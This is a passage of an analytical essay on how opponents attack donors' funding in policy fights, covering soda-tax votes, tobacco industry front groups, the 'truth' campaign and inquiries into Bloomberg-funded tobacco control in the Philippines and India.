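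The vote does weaken Lott's claim that there would be little gun control movement without Bloomberg's billions. A campaign with a small budget and no visible Bloomberg money won easily in a state that had rejected his group's measure. After the Lewiston shooting, Maine's legislature had also extended background checks to private sales at gun shows, part of what Question 3 had proposed. In November 2026 voters in Massachusetts, a much more Democratic state, upheld a broad gun law passed in 2024, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Voters keep gun law intact* (2026).

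### Support for background checks by party

If attacks on Bloomberg had hardened party lines, Republicans and Democrats should have moved apart on background checks while Everytown campaigned for them. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans several times whether private gun sales and sales at gun shows should require a check.

| Support for checks on private and gun show sales (percent) | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
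|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 79 | 88 | 9 |
| 2019 | 82 | 93 | 11 |
| 2021 | 70 | 92 | 22 |

The gap hardly changed between 2015 and 2019, a period that includes both 2016 votes and the NRA's advertising against Bloomberg. It doubled in the next two years because Republican support fell. By then Joe Biden was president and Democrats in Congress were again pushing a background check bill, which gave Republicans a much stronger cue. That is a simpler explanation for the fall than Bloomberg's run for the Democratic presidential nomination in the same period, which tied his name more closely to the party. These national figures could also hide changes in the states where most of the attacks on Bloomberg appeared.

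Politicians have divided far more sharply than voters. When Nevada's legislature replaced Question 1 in 2019, every Republican who voted opposed the new bill and all but one Democrat supported it. Even in 2021, after Republican support had fallen, seven in ten Republicans nationwide told Pew they favoured the checks.

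## Soda taxes: two sides attacking each other's money

Michael Bloomberg also paid for campaigns to tax sugary drinks, where his main opponents were companies that would lose sales if the taxes passed. Both sides had rich funders, and each told voters about the other's funders.

### "Nanny Bloomberg"

In spring 2012 Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, proposed to ban restaurants, cinemas and stadiums from selling sugary drinks larger than 16 ounces (just under half a litre). Within days a full-page advertisement in the New York Times showed him as a nanny in a dowdy dress, with the line "New Yorkers need a mayor, not a nanny" and a question about whether he would limit the width of a pizza slice next (Forer and Katrandjian, *Soft Drink Industry Fights Back, Depicting Bloomberg as Nanny*, 2012).

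The Center for Consumer Freedom bought the advertisement. The Village Voice's *Bloomberg Did Not Particularly Like His Nanny Clothes in Ad* described the Center as a business group funded by restaurants, food companies and individuals. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle, in *Is this an American Beverage Association ad in disguise?* (2012), raised the possibility that the money came from the trade group for Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and other soft-drink makers. Nestle later wrote that the soda and restaurant industries had bought the Center's help. Because the Center did not name its contributors, people who saw the advertisement could not check whether those industries had paid for it.

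The American Beverage Association did pay for another campaign, called New Yorkers for Beverage Choices. ABC News Radio's *Big Soda Ban Riles Industry, Bores New Yorkers* (2012) traced its website to the association's public relations firm and reported that a protest rally at City Hall had drawn only a few dozen people.

The nanny advertisement criticized how Bloomberg used his office, but opponents could later apply the same picture of a meddling rich man to his donations. Despite the advertisement, the city's Board of Health adopted the size limit unanimously, but judges then struck it down. KQED's *Michael Bloomberg Gives $83,000 to Support Berkeley’s Proposed Soda Tax* reports that they objected that the limit left convenience stores free to sell large drinks and that the board had no power to make such a law.

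### Five votes on soda taxes

The table below shows soda taxes that were put to voters. The California results and sums come mainly from the Los Angeles Times' *Country's first soda tax passes* (2014), AJMC's *Soda Taxes Pass in Four Cities, but Tobacco Votes Are Mixed* and Bass's *In $50 million battle, soda tax advocates triumph* (2016). Those for Santa Fe come from CBS News' *Santa Fe voters reject soda tax, hand rare win to industry* and the Associated Press (2017).

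| Vote | Tax per ounce | In favour (percent) | Money for the tax | Bloomberg's part of it | Money against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, 2014 | 1 cent | About 75, passed | About $1 million | About two-thirds | $2.4 million |
| San Francisco, 2014 | 2 cents | 54.5, failed | Too little for mailers or advertisements | None | $9.1 million |
| San Francisco, 2016 | 1 cent | 62, passed | $12 million | More than half | $22 million |
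| Oakland, 2016 | 1 cent | 61, passed | $10 million | Nearly all | $7.5 million |
| Santa Fe, 2017 | 2 cents | 42, failed | About $1.6 million | Most | About $1.6 million |

San Francisco's first proposed soda tax won a majority of the vote but failed because the city had earmarked the revenue for recreation and nutrition programmes. California law required a two-thirds vote for earmarked local taxes but only a simple majority for taxes that went into a city's general fund.

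### Berkeley and San Francisco in 2014

By 2014 the beverage industry had defeated about 30 soda taxes around the country. In 2012 it spent $2.5 million in Richmond, a few miles from Berkeley, and won by 34 points, according to The Nation's *Big Soda Is Outspending Its Opposition 10-to-1 to Fight a Soda Tax*. The industry worked there through a "grassroots" group, the Community Coalition Against Beverage Taxes, which tried to exploit racial tension, according to research cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Berkeley's soda tax a sweet victory* (2014).

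Berkeley's campaigners studied that defeat and focused their campaign on the soda industry. They called it "Berkeley vs. Big Soda" and told residents that the industry was spending $20 per voter. One mailer quoted the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, comparing the opposition's campaign to those of tobacco companies.

The opposition attacked Bloomberg's money as soon as he began giving in October. Its spokesman, Roger Salazar, said the donations proved that the tax had never been a local effort. He called it "the 1% pushing a tax on the 99%", according to Berkeleyside's *Michael Bloomberg has now spent $370K in support of Measure D* (2014). By then, the trade association paying for Salazar's campaign had spent about four times as much as the tax's supporters had raised. Supporters could also answer that the whole city council and school board had endorsed the tax, and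 that they had been campaigning for months before Bloomberg donated.

*Soda tax debates in Berkeley and San Francisco* (Somji, Nixon and colleagues, 2016) counts the arguments each side used. The paper comes from the Berkeley Media Studies Group, which helps public health advocates, so it describes the industry unfavorably, but the counts are useful. The pro-tax campaign mentioned the industry's spending in 42 percent of its tweets in Berkeley and 55 percent in San Francisco. Before the vote, the industry's conduct made up 37 percent of the pro-tax arguments in newspaper coverage of Berkeley and 26 percent in coverage of San Francisco.

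The industry's side attacked its opponents' conduct far less. These attacks made up 5 percent of the anti-tax arguments in the Berkeley coverage and 1 percent in San Francisco's. In Berkeley, the opposition preferred to point out odd exemptions, such as a sugary coffee drink that would escape the tax. In San Francisco, it called itself the Coalition for an Affordable City and talked about the cost of living.

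Berkeley provides the best evidence that attacking the industry's money worked. Support for a ballot measure usually falls during a campaign, as it did for Maine's background checks. In Berkeley it rose from 66 percent in an early city poll to about 75 percent on election day, even though the opposition had bought all the advertising space in one of the city's train stations. But the measure's endorsements may explain the rise equally well. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Berkeley first US city to approve soda tax* reports that the NAACP was an early supporter and that Linda Maio, a city council member, credited local planning.

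San Francisco's campaigners mentioned the industry's spending even more often on Twitter, but their tax did 20 points worse in the vote. The comparison is unfair because their tax was twice as high and they could not afford to reach most voters, but it does suggest that campaigners could not win votes with this message without money or an organisation to deliver it.

Somji and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that social media users were far more likely to like or share posts about the industry's bad behaviour. People who followed the campaign mostly supported the tax already, so the finding shows that the message excited supporters. Their excitement was valuable to a campaign that relied on volunteers, but the finding doesn't show that anyone changed sides.

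Some voters probably never heard who funded the opposition. English-language newspapers usually reported that the beverage association funded the Coalition for an Affordable City, but reporters never mentioned this funding in the seven Spanish-language articles that Somji and colleagues found.

### San Francisco and Oakland in 2016

San Francisco tried again in 2016 with half the tax rate. The new measure had no earmark, so it needed only a simple majority (Medical Xpress, 2016). This time Bloomberg paid for much of the campaign. Support rose by more than seven percentage points, but too much had changed since the previous attempt to tell how much his money contributed or whether his name lost any votes. The opposition spent about $40 per registered voter, according to SPUR (2017), a Bay Area policy group.

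In Oakland, each campaign committee's official name had to include its main funders. The pro-tax committee's name ended "with major funding from Michael Bloomberg and Action Now Initiative", a nonprofit funded by the Texas billionaire John Arnold and his wife. The opposing committee's name included the beverage association's political committee, according to Oakland North's *Campaigns on Oakland’s Measure HH spar over “soda” vs. “grocery” tax* (2016). Anyone who read the small print could see who funded each side and discount its claims accordingly. Bloomberg's funding was less visible in Philadelphia, where he gave $1.5 million to a pro-tax group that did not have to name its donors, KQED reported.

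Supporters of Oakland's tax could no longer say they were badly outspent. Bass's figures show them spending more than their opponents, while SPUR counted nearly $7 million on each side. One volunteer still told Oakland North, "We're going up against a billionaire industry," although a billionaire was funding almost all of the pro-tax campaign. The tax passed easily. Being the underdog may have helped in Berkeley, but it evidently wasn't necessary to win.

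The opposition spent its money mostly on calling the measure a "grocery tax". It argued that small shops would have to raise all their prices to cover the cost, and aimed this message particularly at poorer neighbourhoods. An East Oakland resident quoted in *Oakland's Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Tax* remembered getting flyers about four days a week for three months.

Some people treated the source of the flyers as evidence against them. Readers commenting on Oakland North's article reasoned that soda companies would not fight the tax unless it would reduce their sales. This inference is reasonable but limited, because companies would also fight a tax that cut their profit on each bottle without reducing how much people drank. By then there was better evidence from Berkeley, where the public health researcher Jennifer Falbe and colleagues had found a 21 percent fall in consumption of sugary drinks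 in lower-income neighbourhoods. Falbe had also interviewed 19 businesses there, and none reported raising the prices of anything other than drinks, which was direct evidence against the grocery claim in a way that facts about its sponsor were not.

Garcia, Mejia and colleagues (2023), in *Pro- and Anti-Tax Framing in News Articles About California Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Tax*, studied newspaper coverage of the soda taxes in Berkeley, San Francisco, Oakland and nearby Albany from 2014 to 2018. The most common argument for the taxes was the industry's behaviour during the campaigns, which appeared in 43 percent of the 147 articles sampled. People from the pro-tax coalitions appeared in 8 percent of the articles, and people from industry-funded front groups in 16 percent. All four cities adopted a tax, so the study has no losing campaign for comparison. Garcia and colleagues also say they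 cannot tell whether the arguments persuaded readers.

### Santa Fe and Cook County

Santa Fe, New Mexico, held a special election in May 2017 on a two-cent soda tax to pay for 1,000 preschool places. The two sides spent similar amounts, together about $163 for every ballot cast. The largest opposition committee, Better Way for Santa Fe & Pre-K, had raised all of its $1.3 million in cash from the beverage association, according to Peters (2017). After the tax lost by 16 points, the committee said people had seen through "the political agenda of outside forces", the Washington Free Beacon reported. Bloomberg had by then given about $1.5 million to support the tax, so the charge was true, but the committee relied just as much on outside money.

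Voters heard at least as much about prices. Opponents warned that a can of soda would cost nearly 25 cents more and sent flyers showing sad children at an expensive lemonade stand. Other mailers showed bundles of $100 bills to suggest that the city already had enough money for preschool. The tax had local support from the mayor, teachers' unions and the Catholic Church. Turnout was a record for a special election in the city, so a small, unrepresentative electorate doesn't explain the defeat.

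In November 2016 the elected board of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, passed a one-cent tax by a single vote. County officials described the revenue as crucial to closing budget gaps and saving public safety jobs, according to Bond Case Briefs' *As Soda Taxes Gain Wider Acceptance, Your Bottle May Be Next* (2016). *Soda Taxes*, a commentary in a health policy journal, notes that supporters there played down public health to emphasise the budget.

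The tax took effect in August 2017, and residents were soon furious. Bloomberg spent more than $5 million on advertisements that defended the tax and stressed children's health, while the beverage association funded the Can the Tax Coalition. Opponents complained about interference by a New York billionaire, but they talked mostly about higher prices and shoppers driving to neighbouring counties. On October 11 the board voted 15 to 2 to repeal the tax.

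Nobody has separated the effect of the attacks on Bloomberg from that of the tax itself, so we have only the sequence of events. Even if none of their constituents cared about Bloomberg, the commissioners had a strong reason to change their minds, because constituents were paying the tax at the till and most of the commissioners would soon face re-election. Bloomberg's advertisements also gave a different reason for the tax than county officials had, which may have made both reasons less convincing.

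### Mexico's national tax

Bloomberg had already helped win a much bigger victory in Mexico. His foundation, Bloomberg Philanthropies, supported the main Mexican groups campaigning for a soda tax in 2012 and 2013, according to *The political economy of sugar-sweetened beverage taxation in Latin America*. Berkeleyside put his contribution at $10 million and *The Political Determinants of Oral Health Inequalities* at $16.5 million. The industry attacked the campaign as foreign interference, an obvious charge because an American billionaire was supporting it.

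However, the groups had their own standing in Mexico. The consumer organisation El Poder del Consumidor led a large alliance, and Mexico's national public health institute supplied the research used to design the tax, according to *The Role of Public Nutrition Research Organizations*. Congress rejected a soda tax in May 2013 but approved one that October, after the finance ministry had included it in a wider tax reform.

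Foreign funding therefore did not stop the government from adopting the tax. The finance ministry wanted revenue and did not have to win a referendum. The industry may have got more from lobbying than from attacking Bloomberg, since the government cut the proposed tax from 20 percent to one peso per litre, or roughly 10 percent. Some observers suspected that the industry had influenced the cut, but the exact reasons for it are unclear.

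### What separated the wins from the losses

The industry had a product to sell in every one of these fights, and Bloomberg was an outsider in all of them, so neither fact can explain why Oakland approved its tax and Santa Fe did not. The industry's stake may help explain why supporters attacked its money so much more than the industry attacked Bloomberg's. Opponents could call him a nanny or an outsider, but they could not plausibly say that he would profit from the taxes.

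The size of the tax fits the results better. The one-cent taxes in the table got between 61 and 75 percent of the vote, and the two-cent taxes got 42 and 54.5 percent. Boulder, Colorado, approved a two-cent tax in 2016 with 55 percent. But Richmond's one-cent tax lost by 34 points, so a low rate is not enough to win.

Local leadership probably made some of the difference between Richmond and Berkeley. Howard Wolfson, Bloomberg's adviser, said after the Berkeley vote that Bloomberg looked for "a strong, locally led effort" before giving, according to GBH's *How Did Berkeley Pass a Soda Tax?* (2014). It is hard to tell how much local support helped, because Bloomberg was choosing campaigns that already looked promising, and Santa Fe's campaign lost despite having plenty of local support.

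Earmarking the revenue gave voters a reason to accept the tax, but in California it also raised the share of the vote needed to win. In Santa Fe, it let opponents say they supported preschool and only wanted the city to pay for it another way.

In *Can U.S. local soda taxes continue to spread?*, Paarlberg, Mozaffarian and Micha (2017) concluded that a local tax needs three things to pass: Democratic dominance, outside money for its supporters, and a message suited to the process. They thought health worked best in ballot campaigns and revenue in council votes. Santa Fe's supporters emphasised preschool rather than health in a ballot campaign and lost, which fits this account. Cook County had a Democratic majority and used the recommended revenue message, but its tax lasted four months, so the conditions may help a tax to pass without helping it to survive.

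We can learn little from these fights about whether attacks on donors harden party lines, because most of these places had too few Republicans to affect the result. By 2021, only local governments run by Democrats had adopted soda taxes in the United States, according to *Effectiveness and Policy Determinants of Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Taxes*. Republicans tend to oppose new taxes whoever pays for the campaign, so Bloomberg's involvement may not explain this party split.

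California's politicians still bargained with the beverage industry after the Bay Area votes. In 2018 the industry backed a ballot measure that would have made it harder for local governments to raise taxes of any kind. It withdrew the measure after the legislature agreed to ban new local soda taxes until 2031.

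## Tobacco: hidden company money and attacks on Bloomberg's grants

The Center for Consumer Freedom, which pictured Bloomberg as a nanny in 2012, began in 1995 as the Guest Choice Network. The lobbyist Richard Berman founded it with $600,000 from Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes. Philip Morris wanted it to look like the restaurant trade's own campaign against smoking bans, according to *‘To quarterback behind the scenes, third-party efforts’* (Fallin, Grana and Glantz, 2013) in the journal Tobacco Control.

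Both sides of the tobacco fight have attacked each other's funding. Health campaigners exposed cigarette companies for funding groups that appeared independent. Politicians friendly to the industry, and later vaping advocates, attacked Bloomberg's grants to governments and health charities.

### The National Smokers Alliance

By the late 1980s American cities were passing smoke-free laws. The public distrusted cigarette companies, so instead of fighting the laws in their own names, Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds began organising "smokers' rights" groups. Reynolds paid field coordinators to recruit members, hold meetings and hand out petitions, model letters to newspapers and a script for phoning politicians. The members were real smokers, and many no doubt meant what they wrote, but Reynolds had planned the campaign.

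In 1993 Philip Morris and the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller created a national version, the National Smokers Alliance. Burson-Marsteller had set up a unit for grassroots lobbying the year before, according to TobaccoTactics, a University of Bath website that Bloomberg helps to fund. Philip Morris came up with the idea for the Alliance and supplied almost all its money, but presented it as independent. The Alliance's president, Tom Humber, had managed the Philip Morris account at Burson-Marsteller, and its vice president had worked on it. The Alliance claimed to be recruiting thousands of smokers a week, according to SourceWatch's *National Smokers Alliance*.

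Critics connected the Alliance to Philip Morris while the Alliance was still recruiting, but the proof of how it worked came from the tobacco companies' own files. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) recounts that someone leaked a few thousand documents to a tobacco researcher in 1994, and that the companies released millions more under a 1998 legal settlement with 46 states. Researchers could then read the companies' plans and budgets instead of inferring their intentions from their donations.

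The dates don't fit well with the idea that exposure destroyed the Alliance. It was active from 1994 to 1999, mostly before the settlement, and its efforts to weaken tobacco rules and taxes succeeded in only some campaigns, according to *Consent and counter-mobilization* (2007). Fallin and colleagues also judge that the smokers' rights groups failed to stop local smoke-free laws. Philip Morris may have stopped funding the Alliance because it did not work. When Humber announced in 2001 that the Alliance would close, some of its money went to another group he had founded, the Center for Individual Freedom.

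### Citizens for a Sound Economy and the Tea Party

The companies also worked through groups that already had their own reasons to oppose taxes and regulation. A former Reynolds coordinator said anti-tax groups were attractive because "you didn't have to defend your position on tobacco."

Citizens for a Sound Economy, which David Koch and the economist Richard Fink founded in 1984, was one of the most important of these groups. Fallin and colleagues traced at least $5.3 million to it from tobacco companies, mainly Philip Morris, between 1991 and 2002. The documents connect some of this money to particular jobs. When President Clinton proposed a cigarette tax of 75 cents a pack to help pay for health reform, Philip Morris gave the group $400,000 to pressure undecided Democrats on a House committee. In 1999 a Philip Morris vice president defended the group's funding by pointing out that the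 group had produced several thousand calls to Congress about a federal lawsuit against the industry.

The companies also wanted help on subjects that seemed unrelated to cigarettes. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to consider regulating nicotine as a drug. The next year Citizens for a Sound Economy ran radio advertisements called "Death by Regulation", which accused the agency of approving medicines so slowly that patients died. A Philip Morris plan from October 1995 proposed a "broad non-tobacco-based attack" on the agency, so that moderates in Congress would vote to take away any power it had over tobacco. Patients may in fact have died because of slow approvals, but listeners could not have known that a cigarette maker was paying the group, or why the company would want a weaker FDA.

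The National Smokers Alliance was wholly a tobacco creation, but Citizens for a Sound Economy had money from oil, chemical and drug companies as well as tobacco companies. It would probably have opposed most new taxes even without the tobacco money. In 2003 and 2004 it split into FreedomWorks and Americans for Prosperity, the group whose advertisements provoked Harry Reid in 2014.

Both successors helped to organise the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that became prominent in 2009. Fallin and colleagues argue that the movement therefore grew partly out of decades of work by tobacco companies and other corporations. They found that former tobacco consultants worked for Tea Party organisations and that Citizens for a Sound Economy had set up a "US Tea Party" website in 2002. They also quote a Reynolds executive who proposed in 1990 a national movement around "freedom, choice and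 privacy".

Tea Party leaders called this absurd. In Fox News' *Taxpayer money used to investigate Tea Party?*, they objected that the two successor groups were only part of the movement and that Fallin and colleagues had left out Tea Party Patriots, a large national network with its own management. The president of Americans for Prosperity said that tobacco taxes were a tiny part of its work. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *NIH-Funded Conspiracy Theory Smearing Tea Party Gets Even Wackier* pointed out that the 2009 protesters were angry about bailouts, stimulus spending and health reform. It added that the same reasoning would make Al Gore a tobacco invention, because he had taken money from cigarette makers.

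Stanton Glantz, the paper's senior author, replied that the critics were "arguing with things we didn't say". The paper does list other causes, including the bailouts and Barack Obama's election. But Glantz also told Fox News that the grassroots part of the Tea Party "pretty much originated with that smokers' rights ...", which goes well beyond the evidence. So does the DeSmog headline *Study Confirms Tea Party Was Created by Big Tobacco and Billionaires* (2013).

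The payments are well documented in publicly available files. These show that tobacco companies supported an organisation whose successors later helped run Tea Party events, but not that the protesters would have stayed at home without the money. The paper itself cites a 2011 survey that suggests the money had not changed supporters' views of smoking. In states without smoke-free laws, 72 percent of people who identified with the Tea Party favoured such laws, compared with 75 percent of those who opposed it.

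Republicans then attacked the paper's funder, the federal National Institutes of Health (NIH). At a House hearing in March 2013, Representative Andy Harris complained that taxpayers had paid for a partisan study. Francis Collins, the NIH's director, said he was "quite troubled" by it, according to The Scientist's *NIH Funding Spat*. Research Professional News' *No smoke without ire* (2013) reported that he added, "We thought we were funding a different kind of research." But he did not want the NIH to supervise everything its researchers did. The paper does not seem to have held back the Koch network's spending in 2014.

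### What the "truth" campaign did to youth smoking

The best evidence that exposing the companies changed ordinary people's behaviour comes from "truth", a national advertising campaign that began in 2000. The American Legacy Foundation ran it with money from the 1998 settlement. The advertisements told teenagers how cigarette companies had denied the dangers of smoking and targeted young customers.

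*Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010* summarises the best-known evaluation of the campaign, by Matthew Farrelly and colleagues. They followed a group of people, aged 12 to 17 in 1997, until 2004. The advertisements reached some television markets much more than others, so the researchers could check whether fewer young people started smoking in those markets. They estimated that the campaign might have kept as many as 450,000 people from starting between 2000 and 2004.

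Cigarette prices also rose sharply after the settlement, and youth smoking was falling across the country. Comparing television markets helps to remove the effect of these national changes, but advertising was not randomly assigned to markets, so those with more "truth" advertising could have differed in other ways, such as local taxes or smoke-free laws.

A second approach was to ask young people which advertisements they remembered. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, surveyed the same young people repeatedly and found that those who recalled "truth" were less likely to start smoking. Those who recalled "Think. Don't Smoke", a campaign that Philip Morris paid for, became more likely to say they would smoke soon. This suggests that the "truth" result wasn't simply due to teenagers who dislike smoking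 paying more attention to advertisements against it, because that should have made the company's campaign look good as well. One of the four researchers worked for the foundation that ran "truth", which is a reason for some caution.

The campaigns also seem to have changed what people thought of the companies. In a survey in the same review, the odds of believing that cigarette companies lie were 1.6 times as high among young adults in states with aggressive campaigns against the industry as among those in states with none. If half the young adults in states without campaigns believed it, about 62 percent would believe it in the campaign states. *Anti-industry beliefs and attitudes mediate the effect of culturally tailored anti-smoking messages* reports that such beliefs statistically help explain why people who saw "truth" smoked less.

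The effect may fade without constant advertising. Florida ran an earlier "truth" campaign from 1998 and then dismantled it. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) found that teenage smoking was still falling in 2004, but by 2006 it had risen among those aged 16 or older. The study had no comparison state, so something else could have caused the rise.

Unlike Reid's attack on the Kochs, the "truth" anti-smoking campaign was nonpartisan, and teenagers who believed it could act on it by not smoking. But the campaign told people about both deception and disease, so its evaluations can't show how much learning about a hidden sponsor matters by itself. Laboratory studies of front groups can separate the two effects.

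### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

Tobacco companies kept working through other organisations, and health campaigners continued to expose them. When Britain considered plain cigarette packs, groups with financial ties to the industry carried out 60 percent of the opposition's activity and produced 88 percent of its research, according to *Standardised tobacco packaging*. They seldom mentioned these ties. Parliament still approved plain packs in 2015. *Advocacy counterstrategies to tobacco industry interference in policymaking*, a review of research from several countries, found that the most common response to interference was exposing the industry's conduct, which appeared in 22 of the papers reviewed (73 percent).

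Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, funded research more openly in 2017. That September Derek Yach, a former head of the World Health Organization's tobacco programme, announced the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, to which the company had promised $80 million a year for 12 years (*Where There’s Smoke, There’s Fire*). The foundation would pay for research on quitting and on less harmful products, and it described itself as free from the company's control. But the company was then introducing devices that heat tobacco without burning it, and would benefit if health experts recommended them.

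The foundation announced its funding itself, but the World Health Organization (WHO) still refused to work with it in 2017, and again in early 2019, when the foundation wrote to the WHO's executive board offering to help cut smoking. *Public health round-up* reports that the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, advised governments to refuse as well. *Heated tobacco products* reports that in January 2018 the deans of 17 American and Canadian schools of public health said they would not take the foundation's money.

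*The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes nearly all official bodies and credible charities as refusing any association with the foundation, and attributes this entirely to the foundation's funding rather than its arguments. Funding would be a poor reason to reject a claim, but it mattered to the WHO's choice of partner because a partnership would have lent the WHO's reputation to a cigarette company whatever the research found. An international treaty on tobacco control also requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. The drawback of such a rule is that good research on quitting may go unfunded, or unread if the foundation pays for it.

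Some researchers did accept the money, and readers did not always learn of it. A British medical journal published a *Correction* (2021) to an article about smoking during the COVID-19 pandemic. The author had declared that he and the centre he directed had no tobacco industry funding, although the centre had received grants from the foundation. He had not used the grants for the article.

In 2023 Philip Morris International made a final payment and ended the agreement, having paid much less than it had originally pledged. The foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking in 2024 and said it would no longer accept tobacco money. The refusals must have made the arrangement less attractive to both sides, although neither had to give that as its reason for ending it.

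### The Philippine inquiry

Bloomberg's foundation has paid for tobacco control in many poorer countries since 2007, often through partners such as the International Union Against Tuberculosis and Lung Disease. In October 2020 the Philippine Food and Drug Administration held an online consultation on rules for vaping and heated tobacco. Representative Estrellita Suansing asked whether the agency had received foreign money. The agency admitted that it had, and Suansing and a colleague moved to suspend the consultations, according to *House suspends public consultations on vape, heated tobacco*.

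A committee of the Philippine House of Representatives held hearings in March and June 2021, and its draft report describes the grant in detail. The Union had awarded the regulator $150,430 for a project that ran from February 2017 to June 2020, and the government expected to add $335,864. Most of the grant paid for temporary staff, who studied the science and other countries' rules. One lawmaker called the grant "tantamount to bribery," according to *Philippines lawmakers push back against Bloomberg*, a report in the trade magazine Tobacco Asia.

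The regulator had good answers to the charge of bribery. The law allowed it to accept grants, no official had personally received any money, and government auditors had found nothing wrong. Its director general testified that the grant application had not promised a ban or any other particular policy. Health groups had asked for a total ban on vaping products, but the agency's December 2020 order regulated them instead. An assistant commissioner of the Civil Service Commission told the committee that the grant broke no law, and would have done so only if the donor had interfered directly in writing the rules.

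The lawmakers had a stronger case on disclosure and impartiality. An organisation that campaigned against tobacco was paying temporary staff to review the evidence for tobacco rules, and companies affected by those rules learned of this only because Suansing asked. Permanent officials wrote the final text, but they relied on the temporary staff's research. The committee reasonably said the regulator should have announced the grant when the consultation began.

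The draft goes much further. Despite the civil service official's testimony, it concludes that officials might be liable under anti-graft and ethics laws. It also suggests that the Union and Bloomberg's organisation might have broken a law on foreign agents, although the committee never asked the Justice Department whether they had registered.

Some of the attackers had interests of their own. Deogracias Savellano, who initiated the hearing, represents a province that contains the country's self-styled tobacco capital, according to VERA Files' *Philippines tobacco industry’s laboratory rat*. He told the committee that his job was to protect tobacco farmers. The committee also objected much less to money from companies that sold tobacco than to money from a charity that opposed it. After the health department delayed using 373 respirators donated by a tobacco businessman's group, the committee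 criticized a 2010 civil service rule that officials had used to refuse gifts from the industry. It wanted the government to accept such donations, with limits on communication between the government and the industry.

In July 2022 a new law moved most regulation of vaping products to the trade department and lowered the minimum purchase age from 21 to 18, a serious defeat for the regulator and the groups Bloomberg supported. But the House had passed its version in May 2021, before the committee's second hearing, so lawmakers did not need the committee's findings to support it. The inquiry may have made the regulator an easier target, or it may just have been part of an effort to loosen the rules.

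### India's licences for foreign money

Indian charities need a licence from the Home Ministry to accept foreign donations, so the ministry can cut off a donor without changing any tobacco law. In April 2017 it revoked the licence of the Public Health Foundation of India, and one of its stated reasons was that the group had lobbied politicians and the media on tobacco. The group denied this, pointing out that the government had helped create it in 2006 and that it ran projects for the health ministry, according to Governance Now's *PHFI denies lobbying with parliamentarians on tobacco control policy* (2017).

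That August, Kalra (2017), in *Bloomberg charity scrutinized by India for anti-tobacco funding, lobbying*, reported that the Indian government had been investigating how Bloomberg's foundation paid for campaigning. According to Tobacco Reporter's *Lives versus livelihoods* (2017), intelligence officials accepted in a 2016 note that the aim of ridding India of tobacco "cannot be faulted", but complained that foreign money was targeting an industry with $5 billion in annual revenue and millions of workers. State-owned institutions held a large stake in ITC, India's biggest cigarette maker.

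The ministry also refused to renew the licences of four groups that had taken Bloomberg's money. A senior official confirmed that it refused because the groups had lobbied against tobacco, according to Odisha NGOs' *For 'lobbying' violating FCRA norms* (2017). Only two years earlier, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had called Bloomberg a "friend" and started a joint project with him on cities. The Wire's *Stop interfering in health sector NGO efforts to reduce tobacco* reported that a Tata hospital protested to Modi and the ministry.

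In December 2018 Delhi's city government barred another Bloomberg-backed group from tobacco work. The complaint here was specifically about secrecy, because the group had asked to work with the city but had not given officials the details of its foreign funding that they requested (Business Standard's *Delhi govt bars Bloomberg-funded charity body from tobacco control work*). Delhi then required other foreign-funded groups to get approval first (NDTV's *Delhi government bars Bloomberg-funded charity from tobacco control work*).

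A government may reasonably want to know when foreigners pay for lobbying, and many countries restrict foreign money in politics. But India applied this principle unevenly. In 2018 its parliament exempted political parties from scrutiny of foreign donations going back to 1976 (The Wire Science, 2018).

India banned the sale of e-cigarettes in 2019, so cutting off the groups did not make it friendlier to nicotine products. Restrictions on charities have kept growing. In June 2026 the Home Ministry gave itself wider powers over the work and leadership of any organisation with foreign funding, according to Amnesty International's *India* (2026). The campaign against Bloomberg's grants was a small part of a policy that covers far more than tobacco.

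### Vaping and the power of a single donor

Vaping advocates make a different complaint about Bloomberg. E-cigarettes deliver nicotine without burning tobacco, and most experts consider them much less harmful than smoking. Trials have found that they help some smokers quit. Bloomberg and the groups he supports have concentrated on the danger that e-cigarettes will addict teenagers who would never have smoked.

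In September 2019 Bloomberg and Matthew Myers, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, announced a three-year, $160 million campaign against teenage vaping, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Bloomberg’s Millions Funded an Effective Campaign Against Vaping* (2021). *A crusade against vaping, with unintended consequences* (Gunther, 2021) reports that Bloomberg also spent millions of dollars of his own on two San Francisco ballot measures. His side won both votes. In 2018 voters kept a ban on flavoured tobacco products, and the next year they rejected, by about four to one, a measure, backed by the e-cigarette company Juul, to overturn the city's ban on selling e-cigarettes.

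Vaping among American school pupils fell sharply from 2019 to 2020. Myers credited Bloomberg's funding with "measurable, significant results". The funding may well have helped, but an outbreak of lung injuries also frightened people in autumn 2019, and that December Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco and e-cigarettes to 21.

Some of the critics sell or promote vaping products, and some have older ties to the tobacco industry. Fallin and colleagues list Americans for Tax Reform among the organisations that tobacco companies funded. Its *Bloomberg Exposed* blamed Bloomberg's money for restrictive policies in the Philippines, Armenia and Vietnam, and predicted that "millions of Armenians and Vietnamese" would die from smoking as a result, though Armenia has only about three million people. But other critics have spent decades trying to reduce smoking, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's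 *How a Debate Over Vaping Might Derail the War on Tobacco* describes an anti-smoking movement divided over vaping.

In May 2021 critics wrote to Bloomberg and asked to present their evidence. They noted that his foundation had spent $1.1 billion on tobacco control over the previous decade, and asked how it would find and correct a mistake if its policies harmed the public. Bloomberg turned them down, McDonald reported in *Bloomberg refuses proposed discussion of vaping*. He later committed another $420 million to tobacco control, according to Vaping360's *Bloomberg commits another $420 million to tobacco control*.

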